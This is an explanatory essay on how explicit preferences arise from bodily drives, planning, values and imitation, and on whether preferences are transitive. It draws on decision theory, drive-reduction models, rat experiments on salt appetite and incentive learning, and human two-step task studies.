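# How explicit preferences form from drives, planning, values and imitation, and whether they are transitive

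## What drives, desires, preferences and orderings are

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy and do. Philosophers build theories of rational choice on them, and some also hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies their suitably refined preferences. Psychologists study how people come to have preferences.

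Decision theory, which studies the reasoning behind an agent's choices, usually starts from a person's preferences and asks how they should fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists largely agreed until about 1900 that people act in pursuit of pleasure, so that someone preferred X to Y exactly when X yielded more of it. In 1909 the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Preference then replaced pleasure as the theory's starting point, so the theory no longer explained why people rank things as they do.

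### Ana's lunch

Ana is at a canteen counter that offers cake, soup and salad. She has not eaten since seven and is hungry for the cake. Last month she made a plan to stay healthy, and the salad fits that plan best. Her friends have all taken the soup.

Her hunger is a drive: an internal state that pushes an organism to act in order to correct a bodily need. Psychologists have used the word in many ways. The review *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body* collects several definitions, among them one from Clark Hull, the psychologist most closely associated with drive theory, who also counted motivation that arises from psychological needs. The narrower bodily sense is the useful one here. It rests on homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep their physiological state within narrow bounds. On the drive-reduction theory that *Homeostatic reinforcement learning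 for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* takes as its inspiration, an outcome is rewarding largely because it meets such a need, by bringing the body back towards its set points. Nothing in this picture mentions cake. Bread would correct Ana's deficit too. (Psychologists have since largely moved from drives to the pull of incentives, as Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recounts, so the definition should not be read as a full theory of why people eat.)

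A desire has an object. Ana wants the cake, and wanting it disposes her to pursue it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory ties desire to action. It is usually refined to say that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The simplest version leaves out belief, so it wrongly counts a woman who tends to stutter as desiring to stutter. Ana is disposed to join the queue, ask for a slice and pay for it. She may do none of these because she wants something else more, but she still desires the cake.

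Other theorists tie desire to pleasure, to things appearing good, or to where attention keeps going. The differences between these theories matter less here than the fact that each defines what it is to desire a single thing, *p*. That *p* may be the cake itself or a state of affairs, such as Ana's eating the cake within the next few minutes. It may also be something she rarely thinks about, such as staying healthy. Her desire to stay healthy is a standing desire, meaning an inactive one, for most of the day, and becomes occurrent, or active, when she sees the salad.

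### Why two desires do not make a preference

A preference compares two options. The sociologist Freese (2008) points out in *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior* that a person can prefer X to Y while desiring both or neither. A dental patient who wants neither a filling nor an extraction can still firmly prefer the filling.

"Ana wants the cake" and "Ana wants the salad" can both be true whether she prefers the cake, prefers the salad, is indifferent between them, or has no view on how they compare.

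The blog post *Desires and Preferences* (2007) raises a problem for the idea that preferring X to Y is just having a stronger desire for X. "Greater than" is transitive among numbers, so if preferences were only comparisons of fixed weights, nobody could prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Yet it seems conceivable that someone might be disposed to choose in exactly that way, and most people who object to the pattern call it irrational, not impossible. One commenter replied that the weights could be in order while the person misjudges them, just as someone can claim that Alan is taller than Bill, Bill than Claire, and Claire than Alan. That reply works only if a preference is a belief about one's desires, but the post had identified it with their relative strengths.

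The weights of desires are also hard to define. On a common definition, the stronger of two desires is the one the agent would act on if she could satisfy only one and all else were equal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire notes that a parent's disposition to act for a child's welfare varies with mood and sleepiness, though the parent hardly wants the child's welfare less when tired. It also remains open whether the mind fundamentally works with states directed at a single object or with comparisons. *Preferences vs. Desires* (Schulz 2015) argues that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency can settle the question, but leans towards comparisons because they make some observed patterns of decision easier to explain. Building fixed weights into the definition of a preference would therefore be unwise, because it would settle in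 advance whether cycles can occur.

The word "prefer" also has several everyday senses, and *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (Hausman 2012) distinguishes four. Ana may enjoy cake more than salad. She may judge the salad better than the cake, either in one respect such as health (a partial evaluation) or considering everything she thinks relevant (a total evaluation). When the person behind the counter asks which she would prefer, they are asking which one she will take. The fourth sense, which doesn't apply to Ana, is favouring, as when a university gives some applicants a better chance of admission. Hausman argues that preferences in economics are mostly total evaluations, and an unqualified "Ana prefers the soup" is best read that way. Ana's partial evaluations can conflict without her being confused, since she can rank cake above salad for taste and below it for health.

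### Choices, dispositions and explicit preferences

A choice is an event, such as Ana taking the soup at ten past one. It depends on her beliefs and the available options as well as her preferences, so she may not choose what she prefers. She might prefer the cake, everything considered, but take the soup because she wrongly thinks the last slice has gone. Freese gives a similar example of someone who prefers chocolate ice cream but takes vanilla because the chocolate scoop is half melted. How closely preference and choice are connected is still disputed. Revealed preference theory holds that preferences are patterns in choice, while mentalism holds that they are mental states that help cause it.

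A disposition to choose lies between the two. Suppose Ana has taken the soup at lunch on most days for a year because it is nearest the till, and has never compared it with the salad. An observer could predict her lunch, but Ana would have no preference to report, and the prediction might surprise her.

Experiments that Berridge reviews suggest that such dispositions can operate with little contribution from conscious feelings. In one, people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of the drug and chose them over salt water under some conditions, even when the dose was too low to produce any pleasure or arousal they could report. In another, thirsty participants saw happy, neutral or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it, after happy faces than after neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither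 changed the participants' ratings of their own mood. A participant who reported no change in mood could presumably still have said "I'd like the drink", so these results don't show that preferences were missing too. They do make it risky to infer from a regular choice that the person has made a comparison and could state it.

An explicit preference is one that the agent can state and use in reasoning. If Ana explicitly prefers soup to salad and salad to cake, she can tell a friend what to fetch and work out in advance what to do if the soup runs out.

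### Completeness and transitivity

An ordering is a set of preferences over all the options that satisfies two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Decision theorists usually write them with a relation of weak preference. A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. Two further relations follow from it:

- A ≻ B (strict preference) holds when A ≽ B and not B ≽ A.
- A ~ B (indifference) holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

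With these in hand, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two conditions as axioms, here with the symbol turned round:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: for any options A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness means that for any two dishes, Ana either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she ranks soup at least as high as salad, and salad at least as high as cake, she ranks soup at least as high as cake.

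The axiom is stated only for weak preference, but it implies that anyone who strictly prefers A to B and B to C also strictly prefers A to C. Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Then A ≽ B and B ≽ C, so A ≽ C. If C ≽ A also held, then C ≽ A and A ≽ B would give C ≽ B, which contradicts B ≻ C. Hence A ≻ C.

Three dishes make three pairs, so if Ana has a strict preference in every pair, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns she could have. Six are orderings, one for each way of ranking the three dishes. The other two are cycles, in which the preferences lead back to the dish they started from. She could prefer cake to soup, soup to salad and salad to cake, or the reverse of all three. Someone who settled each pair by tossing a fair coin would end up with a cycle one time in four. Both cycles are complete, so completeness alone does not rule them out.

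### From an ordering to a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each option, giving preferred options higher numbers and options the agent is indifferent between equal numbers. Suppose Ana's ordering is soup ≻ salad ≻ cake. One way to find the numbers is to count how many dishes each dish is at least as good as, including itself. Soup gets 3, salad 2 and cake 1.

The same count works for any finite ordering, and the argument uses both axioms. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as, so A's count cannot be lower than B's. If the preference is strict, A's count is higher, because it includes A itself and B's does not. Completeness ensures that every pair of options falls under one of these cases.

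Now suppose Ana prefers cake to soup, soup to salad and salad to cake. Her utility function would have to satisfy

u(cake) > u(soup) > u(salad) > u(cake).

The chain starts and ends with u(cake), so u(cake) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible whatever numbers we choose. A missing comparison is also a problem. Any two numbers are either equal or ordered, so a utility function would imply that Ana had a view about cake and salad even if she had none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives the general result that, for a finite set of options, a utility function representing an agent's preferences exists if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Infinite sets require extra conditions.

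These utilities are ordinal, meaning that they represent only the order. The numbers 100, 7 and −4 would represent Ana's ranking of soup, salad and cake as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, and the gap of 93 between soup and salad means nothing. Averages are meaningless too. The same entry compares a pair of prospects with utilities 2 and 4, whose average is 3, with a pair at 0 and 5, whose average is 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four prospects in the same order but lifts the second average to 5, above the first. So saying that Ana maximises utility in this sense means only that she takes the dish she ranks highest, and does not imply that she is after some further thing called utility.

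### Indifference and having no preference

When someone asks Ana to pick between soup and salad, she may shrug because she is indifferent, meaning she has compared them and ranks each at least as high as the other. She may also shrug because she has no preference, meaning neither soup ≽ salad nor salad ≽ soup holds. Only the second case violates completeness, which requires at least one of those two relations to hold.

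Transitivity can help distinguish indifference from a gap in someone's preferences. Suppose Ana shrugs when asked to choose between soup and salad. The canteen then adds a free bread roll to the soup, which she thinks makes it slightly better. If she was indifferent, then soup with a roll ≻ soup and soup ~ salad, so by transitivity soup with a roll ≻ salad. If she still can't say which she prefers, she probably wasn't indifferent. The test presupposes transitivity, so someone who doubts that axiom could read the result as a failure of transitivity instead of a gap.

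The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes three kinds of gap. Some can close in only one way, once the person learns or reflects more. Ana, for example, may not know what is in the soup. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Still others may never close, because the person cannot weigh the advantages of the options against each other. The entry's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

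Many philosophers see nothing irrational in a gap in someone's preferences, because they think rationality constrains the judgements she holds without requiring her to hold one about every pair of options. Most decision theorists adopt a requirement from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that is weaker than completeness: it should be possible to fill the gaps without violating any other requirement, particularly transitivity. If Ana prefers soup to salad and has no view about cake, she meets this requirement, since cake can be ranked anywhere relative to the other two. Cyclic preferences violate it, because filling gaps would not remove the cycle.

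Ana's hunger, her plan and her friends' choices all bear on the same three dishes, and we need to explain how her explicit preferences come from them. We also need to explain whether her raw preferences, the ones these sources produce before she has checked them against each other, amount to an ordering, or whether they can form a cycle when a different consideration decides each pair.

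## How bodily needs become wants for particular things

Any dish on the counter would reduce Ana's energy deficit, but she wants the cake. Her deficit becomes that want in several steps, and only the last involves words.

The body corrects some deficits without any decision, as when a cold animal shivers. Matthen (2023) points out in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that eating can't work this way. An animal has to find food, travel to it and swallow it, which it can't do while sleeping or hiding from a predator. So when energy stores fall, hormones act on the brain and produce an urge to eat, which competes with other urges. Ana doesn't decide to have this urge. If she were absorbed in a difficult paper, she might not notice it, and then it wouldn't lead her to eat.

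Hunger can also start before there is a deficit. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, at the smell of good food, and when they believe, even wrongly, that they ate less than usual at the last meal. Matthen explains this partly by the fact that digestion is slow, so someone who stopped eating only once their energy stores had recovered would eat for hours and take in more than they needed.

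The next step is learning to link relief with something in the world. If a hungry visitor to an unfamiliar city happens to find something delicious on an obscure street, they are more likely to take that street the next time they are hungry there. They now associate hunger with a particular place and food, and can tell a companion what they want. Rats can learn such links too but can't report them, so most of the experimental evidence concerns the steps before a want is put into words.

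### Reward as a fall in drive

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave the idea of drive reduction a mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They combined it with reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from rewards which actions to repeat. An animal's bodily state H is a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as its glucose level and its temperature. Each quantity has a set point, written h₁*, h₂* and so on. Drive is the distance of the state from these set points:

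D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

An outcome K, such as a mouthful of food, moves the state from H to H + K. Its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

The exponents n and m control how steeply drive rises as the deficit grows. For a single variable with n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square root of the deficit's fourth power, which is the deficit squared. An animal that is four units short of food therefore has a drive of 16. One unit of food cuts the deficit to 3 and the drive to 9, so the food is worth 7. For an animal only one unit short, the same food lowers drive from 1 to 0 and is worth 1. At the set point it is worth −1, because eating it moves the animal one unit past the set point and raises drive from 0 to 1.

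If n and m were both 1, each unit of food would be worth 1 until the deficit was gone, however hungry the animal was. Keramati and Gutkin choose n greater than m, and m greater than 1, because rats work harder for food when they are hungrier and a strong need makes things that serve a different need less appealing. The second effect appears if the animal is four units short of water as well as food. Its drive is then √(4⁴ + 4⁴), or about 22.6, and a unit of food lowers it to √(3⁴ + 4⁴), or about 18.4. The food is now worth only about 4.3, although the animal is as hungry as before.

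At any moment, the formula assigns each outcome a single number, so the resulting preferences form an ordering. The ordering changes as the animal eats and drinks, but these changes do not make the preferences cyclic.

It isn't obvious that an animal seeking reward in this sense would look after its body. Each reward is one level of drive minus the next, so the intermediate levels cancel when we add the rewards up. An animal that goes from a deficit of 4 to its set point collects 16 in total, even if it nearly starves on the way. Discounting removes this problem. Suppose the animal multiplies each reward by a factor γ, below 1, for every step of delay. For a route that ends at the set point, the total becomes

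D(H₀) − (1 − γ)S,

where H₀ is the starting state and S is the discounted sum of the drive levels that follow. Since D(H₀) is fixed, the animal gets the most reward by keeping S as small as possible, which means getting close to its set points early and staying there.

This does not yet explain why Ana wants cake in particular. Digestion is too slow for an animal to learn from the fall in drive which mouthful helped. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the animal estimates K from taste and smell, and that this estimate determines the reward. They point to a 1969 experiment by David McFarland, in which thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and made a yellow one deliver water, into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked less as their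 thirst fell. The second group never switched, although the yellow key delivered the same amount of water. Yet when McFarland varied how much water arrived by each route, the animals stopped at a point that depended only on the total. Water therefore met the need by either route, but the animals learned to want it only when they could taste it.

An animal's estimate can be wrong. On this account, an animal that seeks saccharin, which has no calories, is overestimating what it will do for the body. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward from very palatable food. With a squared deficit and T = 3, a unit of such food is worth 2 to an animal already at its set point. The animal keeps eating until it is one unit over, when another unit is worth 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. They added the bonus because other experiments had suggested that palatability can override fullness, so the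 model restates that finding more than it explains it. They acknowledge that the theory covers only rewards that correspond to some regulated bodily quantity, so it doesn't explain how Ana might come to want soup because her friends have it.

### Wanting and liking

Reward is a single quantity in this model, but there is good evidence that it has two components that can occur separately. Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, distinguish "liking", the pleasure of consuming something, from "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it doesn't require thinking about the object, let alone saying that one wants it. The people who worked for doses of cocaine too small to feel had "wanting" without any pleasure they could report.

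Rats can't rate their pleasure, so researchers watch their faces and paws. A rat given sugar sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, and a rat given something that tastes bad gapes and shakes its head. Researchers measure "wanting" by whether the rat approaches, sniffs and nibbles.

According to Berridge and Robinson, large and robust brain systems that include dopamine produce "wanting", while smaller and more fragile systems that don't depend on dopamine produce "liking". They had already argued against treating dopamine as the source of pleasure in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), partly because of which aspects of reward remained after dopamine depletion. The role of dopamine may vary with the need, though. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to Berridge's account,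 had no effect on animals' appetite for salt, although the same drug did affect how much water they drank. The distinction between "wanting" and "liking" could still hold even if dopamine mattered for only some wants.

Bodily state affects how pleasant things are. Warmth is more pleasant when we are cold, and seawater becomes pleasant to an animal short of sodium. Berridge credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with suggesting that bodily state also affects how strongly learned cues attract us. A smell that predicts food would then attract a hungry person more than a full one. It is less clear whether a cue's attraction can change before the animal, in its new bodily state, has tried the food.

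### Rats that sought a cue they had avoided

Sodium shortage is a good test of this because laboratory rats have normally never experienced it, so they can't have learned what salt is like in that state. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with three metal levers (this is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the addiction work). When one lever slid into the cage, with its own sound, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever came with sugar solution, and a third with nothing. The solutions arrived whether or not the rats pressed the levers.

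Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever. One night the experimenters injected them with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any solution, so that a fresh taste of salt could not explain a change in behaviour.

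The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more inclined to chew metal. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, more than 80 per cent of them also showed the licking movements that indicate "liking". They did not taste the salt again until later that day, when they also reacted to it with pleasure. Several days later, once their sodium had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

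The rats approached the lever before they had tasted the salt and found it good, so the cue's value can't have been just a running record of what had followed it. They must have remembered that the lever meant a salty taste, not just something bad, and combined this with their new state. The group was small (the statistics imply about a dozen rats), and Robinson and Berridge allow that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for another lever to become attractive. But the result has precedents. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier experiments in which rats learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When they became short of sodium, they drank the sour or bitter liquid by itself, before they had tasted any salt in that state.

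### Rats that had to taste first

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that a change in a rat's bodily state often didn't change its behaviour unless the rat had already tasted the food or drink in that state. They use the term "incentive learning" for the process by which the rat acquires a new value for the food or drink.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, tested 32 rats in two versions of one experiment. For six days the rats alternated between being thirsty, after 22.5 hours without water, and having free access to water. Half tried a flavoured sugar or starch solution on their thirsty days, and the other half tried it on days with free access to water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Before the test, the experimenters let half of each group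 drink freely again and kept the rest thirsty. During the test the lever delivered nothing, so the rats had to rely on what they had already learned. In a second session the lever delivered the solution again.

| Tried the solution beforehand while | Tested while | Presses with no solution, as % of last training session | Presses with solution restored, as % of last training session |
|---|---|---|---|
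| Full of water | Full of water | 40 | 71 |
| Thirsty | Full of water | 107 | 77 |
| Full of water | Thirsty | 66 | 96 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 | 85 |

In the test without solution, only the rats in the first row pressed reliably less than the others. Those in the second row were no longer thirsty either, but they had never had the solution in that condition, and they pressed about as much as the thirsty rats (their 107 per cent was not statistically reliably higher). When the solution came back, the rats that were full of water pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to how much they had pressed in training. So losing their thirst had made the solution less rewarding, but the rats in the second row did not press less until they got it again.

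In a further experiment, rats that had tried one solution while thirsty and the other while full pressed a lever for one and pulled a chain for the other. When tested while full, they did less of the action that had earned the solution they had tried while full. The cage and its associations were the same for both actions, so the rats must have been using their knowledge of what each action had produced.

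Lopez and colleagues report that Balleine found the same pattern with hunger, using food pellets. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* repeated this finding with rats that, after training instead of before it, tried the pellets when no longer hungry. The size of the effect depended on how much training the rats had received.

### Whether a need acts directly or through experience

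Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dickinson and Dawson that is the closest case to the salt experiment. Hungry rats learned to work for either sugar solution or dry food pellets, and the experimenters then made them thirsty instead. The solution was now more useful, but the rats worked more for it only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this finding with the salt experiment. Rats short of sodium behaved as though they already knew that salt would satisfy them, while thirsty rats seemed not to know this about sugar water.

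One explanation is that the experiments tested different kinds of behaviour. The salt lever was a cue that stood in front of the rat and predicted salt, but pressing it had never produced any. In the other experiments, pressing the lever was a means of getting something that wasn't in front of the rat. A need might immediately change how strongly a cue attracts a rat, but not change how the rat judges whether an action is worth the effort until it tries the outcome again. The division isn't perfect, because in some experiments a shift from thirst to hunger has changed learned actions directly.

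The type of need may also matter. Rats could have an inborn link between a shortage of sodium and the taste of salt, but not between thirst and sweetness. The experiments differ in both the need and the behaviour, so we can't determine how much each contributes by comparing them.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning can accommodate part of each result, depending on what the animal is assumed to store. If the animal stores what the lever predicts, it can work out the lever's value from its current bodily state. When drive is the square of the deficit, one unit of salt is worth −1 to a rat at its set point and 7 to a rat four units short, so the rat's behaviour towards the lever should change immediately. If the animal stores only how rewarding an action was in each bodily state, it can't know the action's value in a new state until it has tried the action in that state. This would explain why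 the thirst experiments required a taste, but it wouldn't by itself explain why rats full of water kept the value they had learned when thirsty.

A bodily need can probably change how strongly a cue attracts an animal before any new experience, but it often changes what the animal will work for only after it has tasted the food in that state. Attraction to cues and willingness to work can therefore favor different things, so even a single need may not produce a single ranking. How far this applies to people is uncertain, because people can learn from being told. If a friend tells Ana that salty broth is good after a long run, she can order it without ever having tried it in that state.

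### Whether an appetite presents its object as good

Ana can now say that she wants the cake. Philosophers disagree about whether the cake must seem good to her for her to want it, or whether she might simply feel drawn to it. A view called the guise of the good holds that anyone who desires something represents it as good in some respect, or as something there is reason to pursue.

Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, tests this view on basic desires, such as the desire for something sweet. People don't decide to have a basic desire. They want the thing for its own sake, and can keep wanting it after judging that they have no reason to act on the desire. Even so, a basic desire seems able to make an action reasonable. If nothing counts against having a sweet snack, wanting one is enough to make eating it sensible.

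The simplest version of the guise of the good, which Alex Gregory defends, identifies a desire with a belief that one has a reason to act. Shaw's counterexample is Tom, who wants a slice of cake only for its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and no pleasure, and tells him so. Tom comes to believe that the coating counts against eating the cake, but he looks at it and still feels inclined to eat it. If his desire had been the belief, it should have ended when the belief did. Gregory responds to a similar case, about heroin, by saying that what remains is a compulsion or drive, not a desire. Shaw thinks this is special pleading, and it seems odd to deny that Tom wants the cake merely because his inclination goes against his better judgement.

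A second version compares desire to perception. The two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we have measured them, and the cake might likewise still appear worth eating. This accounts for Tom's case. But if the cake has to appear to him as something he has a reason to eat, he needs the concept of a reason. A small child who wants ice cream may not have that concept, yet her desire seems to support choosing the ice cream just as an adult's would.

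Shaw's own proposal drops the concept and appeals to biological function. The mechanisms that produce basic desires exist because they led our ancestors to eat, drink and do other things that helped them survive and reproduce. Someone who wants the strawberries at a market stall keeps noticing how red and plump they are, and feels an impulse to give this some weight in deciding what to do. They treat the redness as a reason without having to think that it is one. Shaw assumes that people have reasons to eat and drink, so when the mechanisms work properly, the desire makes the person responsive to real reasons.

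Matthen agrees that hunger gives a person a reason to eat that other considerations can outweigh, but holds that this involves no evaluation. A hungry dog eats what is in its bowl without knowing that the food will do it good. Matthen therefore calls hunger a desire to eat, though on a narrower definition of desire it would be a drive. Matthen also reports that Patrick Butlin disagrees, arguing from Dickinson and Dawson's experiments that hunger is not a desire at all, because it works indirectly, by changing what the animal finds rewarding.

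Matthen distinguishes appetite, which governs when and how much we eat, from pleasure and disgust, which govern what we eat and are felt evaluations of particular foods. On this account, Ana's hunger doesn't present anything as good, but the cake may still seem good to her because it looks creamy or smells sweet. Addiction suggests that we can want a particular thing even when it doesn't seem good to us. Matthen cites Richard Holton and Berridge, who hold that some addicts crave a drug while seeing nothing good in it. Shaw could reply that the mechanism behind the craving is then working outside the conditions it evolved for, and that the craving is still a desire, much as an illusion is still a perception. That reply keeps the link between desire and the good, but bases it on the mechanism's history, so it gives little support to the view that whatever we crave must look good to us at the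 time.

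## How planning makes means wanted

Suppose the canteen takes only cash and Ana has none. She now wants to walk to the cash machine in the lobby, though an hour ago she had no wish to go there. She wants the walk instrumentally, as a means to the cake, whereas she wants to eat the cake for its own sake.

### Planned values and stored values

Ana may come to want the walk by working out where it leads. Decision theorists value an action *a* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the action, and adding the results:

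value(a) = P(o₁ | a) × V(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × V(o₂) + …

Say the cake is worth 10 to Ana, the cereal bar in her bag is worth 2, and the effort of the walk costs her 1. The machine works nine times out of ten. If she gets cash, there is an 80 per cent chance that the cake will still be there when she returns. Whenever she fails to get the cake, she eats the bar. It is easiest to start from the last step:

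- Having cash in hand is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.
- Setting off for the machine is worth 0.9 × 8.4 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 6.76.

Eating the bar straight away is worth only 2, so she sets off. Cash is now worth 8.4 to her although she can't eat it. (Because the sums are averages, these values have to be more than ordinal.)

If a friend tells her before she leaves that the cake is stale, she can recalculate. She would eat the bar whatever happened, so the walk is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and she stays.

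Ana might instead rely on a stored value, which records how well the walk has turned out in the past. After each walk she moves the stored value part of the way towards what she actually got:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error, and α is the learning rate, which lies between 0 and 1. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool et al., 2016) uses a version of this rule that adds the stored value of the next step to the reward. Value then passes backwards along a sequence, so a step that brings no reward can gain value from the step that usually follows it.

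Suppose past walks have left Ana with a stored value of 7, α is one half, and nobody tells her the cake has gone stale. Each walk now yields only 1, because she eats the bar instead. The stored value falls to 4, then 2.5, then 1.75. Relying on it means she never has to think about what the walk is for, but she makes three pointless trips before staying put looks better.

Planned and stored valuation can both make a means wanted. Psychologists usually call the planned kind model-based, because it uses a model of what leads to what, and the stored kind model-free.

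### Making the outcome worthless

Planned and stored values differ when an outcome loses its appeal before the agent has tried the action again. Outcome devaluation experiments create this situation. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design, in which rodents learn to press a lever for food pellets, with either moderate or extensive training. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing to half of the rodents, by letting them eat their fill or by teaching them an aversion to the food. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food. As in the thirst experiments, the lever delivers nothing during the final test.

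An animal should press less if it values pressing by what it leads to, but carry on if it has only a stored value. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first found that animals press less after moderate training but carry on after extensive training, and many later experiments repeated the result. On the usual interpretation, pressing starts as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit, which the animal performs more automatically and without the goal in mind.

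A full animal might press less simply because it has less appetite for anything. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controlled for this by testing each mouse twice, once after 45 minutes' access to the flavour it had earned in training and once after 45 minutes with another flavour. The mice consumed similar amounts on both days, but those with limited training pressed less after access to the flavour they had earned. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats chose between two levers that had earned different foods, and pressed less on the lever for the food they had just filled up on. Feeding the animals beforehand also lets them taste the food while full, so incentive learning can take place before the test.

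There is less agreement about how habits develop. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after two or eight, so their earliest pressing did not look goal-directed. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some, even after at least 100 sessions, although individuals varied. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to induce habits in people. When devaluation is too weak, a person who still partly wants the food has a reason to keep pressing. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) write that experimenters can then mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

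These experiments are good evidence that animals can value an action by its particular outcome, but weaker evidence that repetition reliably removes that link. If repetition sometimes removes it, an animal can keep working for food it no longer wants, and its choices would then be a poor guide to its wants.

### The two-step task

People can plan several steps ahead. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task designed to separate this planning from learning by past reward. Seventeen people completed about 200 trials each. On every trial they chose between two Tibetan characters, which meant nothing to them. Each character led to one coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to another the rest of the time. Participants knew that each character mostly led to one of the screens, but had to discover which.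 On the screen that appeared, they chose between two options that each had some chance of paying money. These chances drifted between 25 and 75 per cent, so participants had to keep learning.

Suppose character A leads to the pink screen 70% of the time and the blue screen 30% of the time, and character B does the reverse. Someone chooses A, lands on blue and wins. If they rely on a stored value for choosing A, the win makes them more likely to choose A again, but if they plan, they should lean towards B, because B leads to blue more often. If the win raises the value of reaching blue by 0.1, the planned value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and that of B by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

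The participants showed both patterns. They tended to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, but this tendency depended on whether the screen that followed had been the usual one. The effect of winning was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the sign of planning in 10, with 7 showing both. Daw and colleagues then fitted each person's choices with a weighted mixture:

value(a) = w × planned value(a) + (1 − w) × stored value(a)

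The median w was 0.39, so the typical participant seemed to rely somewhat more on stored values than on planning.

This estimate assumes that anyone who plans understands the task correctly. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare began to doubt this when their own task produced results that neither kind of learning could explain. They describe what happened in an informal account, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story that gave physical reasons for the rare transitions. With the new instructions, the signs of stored values disappeared. Their poster of the same name (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) reports a median w of 0.76 for a version with magic carpets and 0.79 for one with spaceships, with 45 participants across the two versions. Kool and colleagues had found a median of 0.27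 among 206 people who did the abstract version.

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated agents that only planned, but with mistaken beliefs. One kind treated a particular character as unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. The standard analysis classified these agents as mixtures of planning and stored values. Conversely, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) shows that under some changes to the design, agents with only stored values produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

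*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) concludes that past reward has little if any simple influence on well-instructed people's choices. That may be too strong, because another team gave the magic carpet instructions to 59 students and still found a mixture of planning and simple reward influence. Excluding students who had failed a comprehension question made no real difference. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* also notes that planning earned hardly any extra reward in the original version of the task, so it is unclear how well the w of 0.39 found there reflects what people can do.

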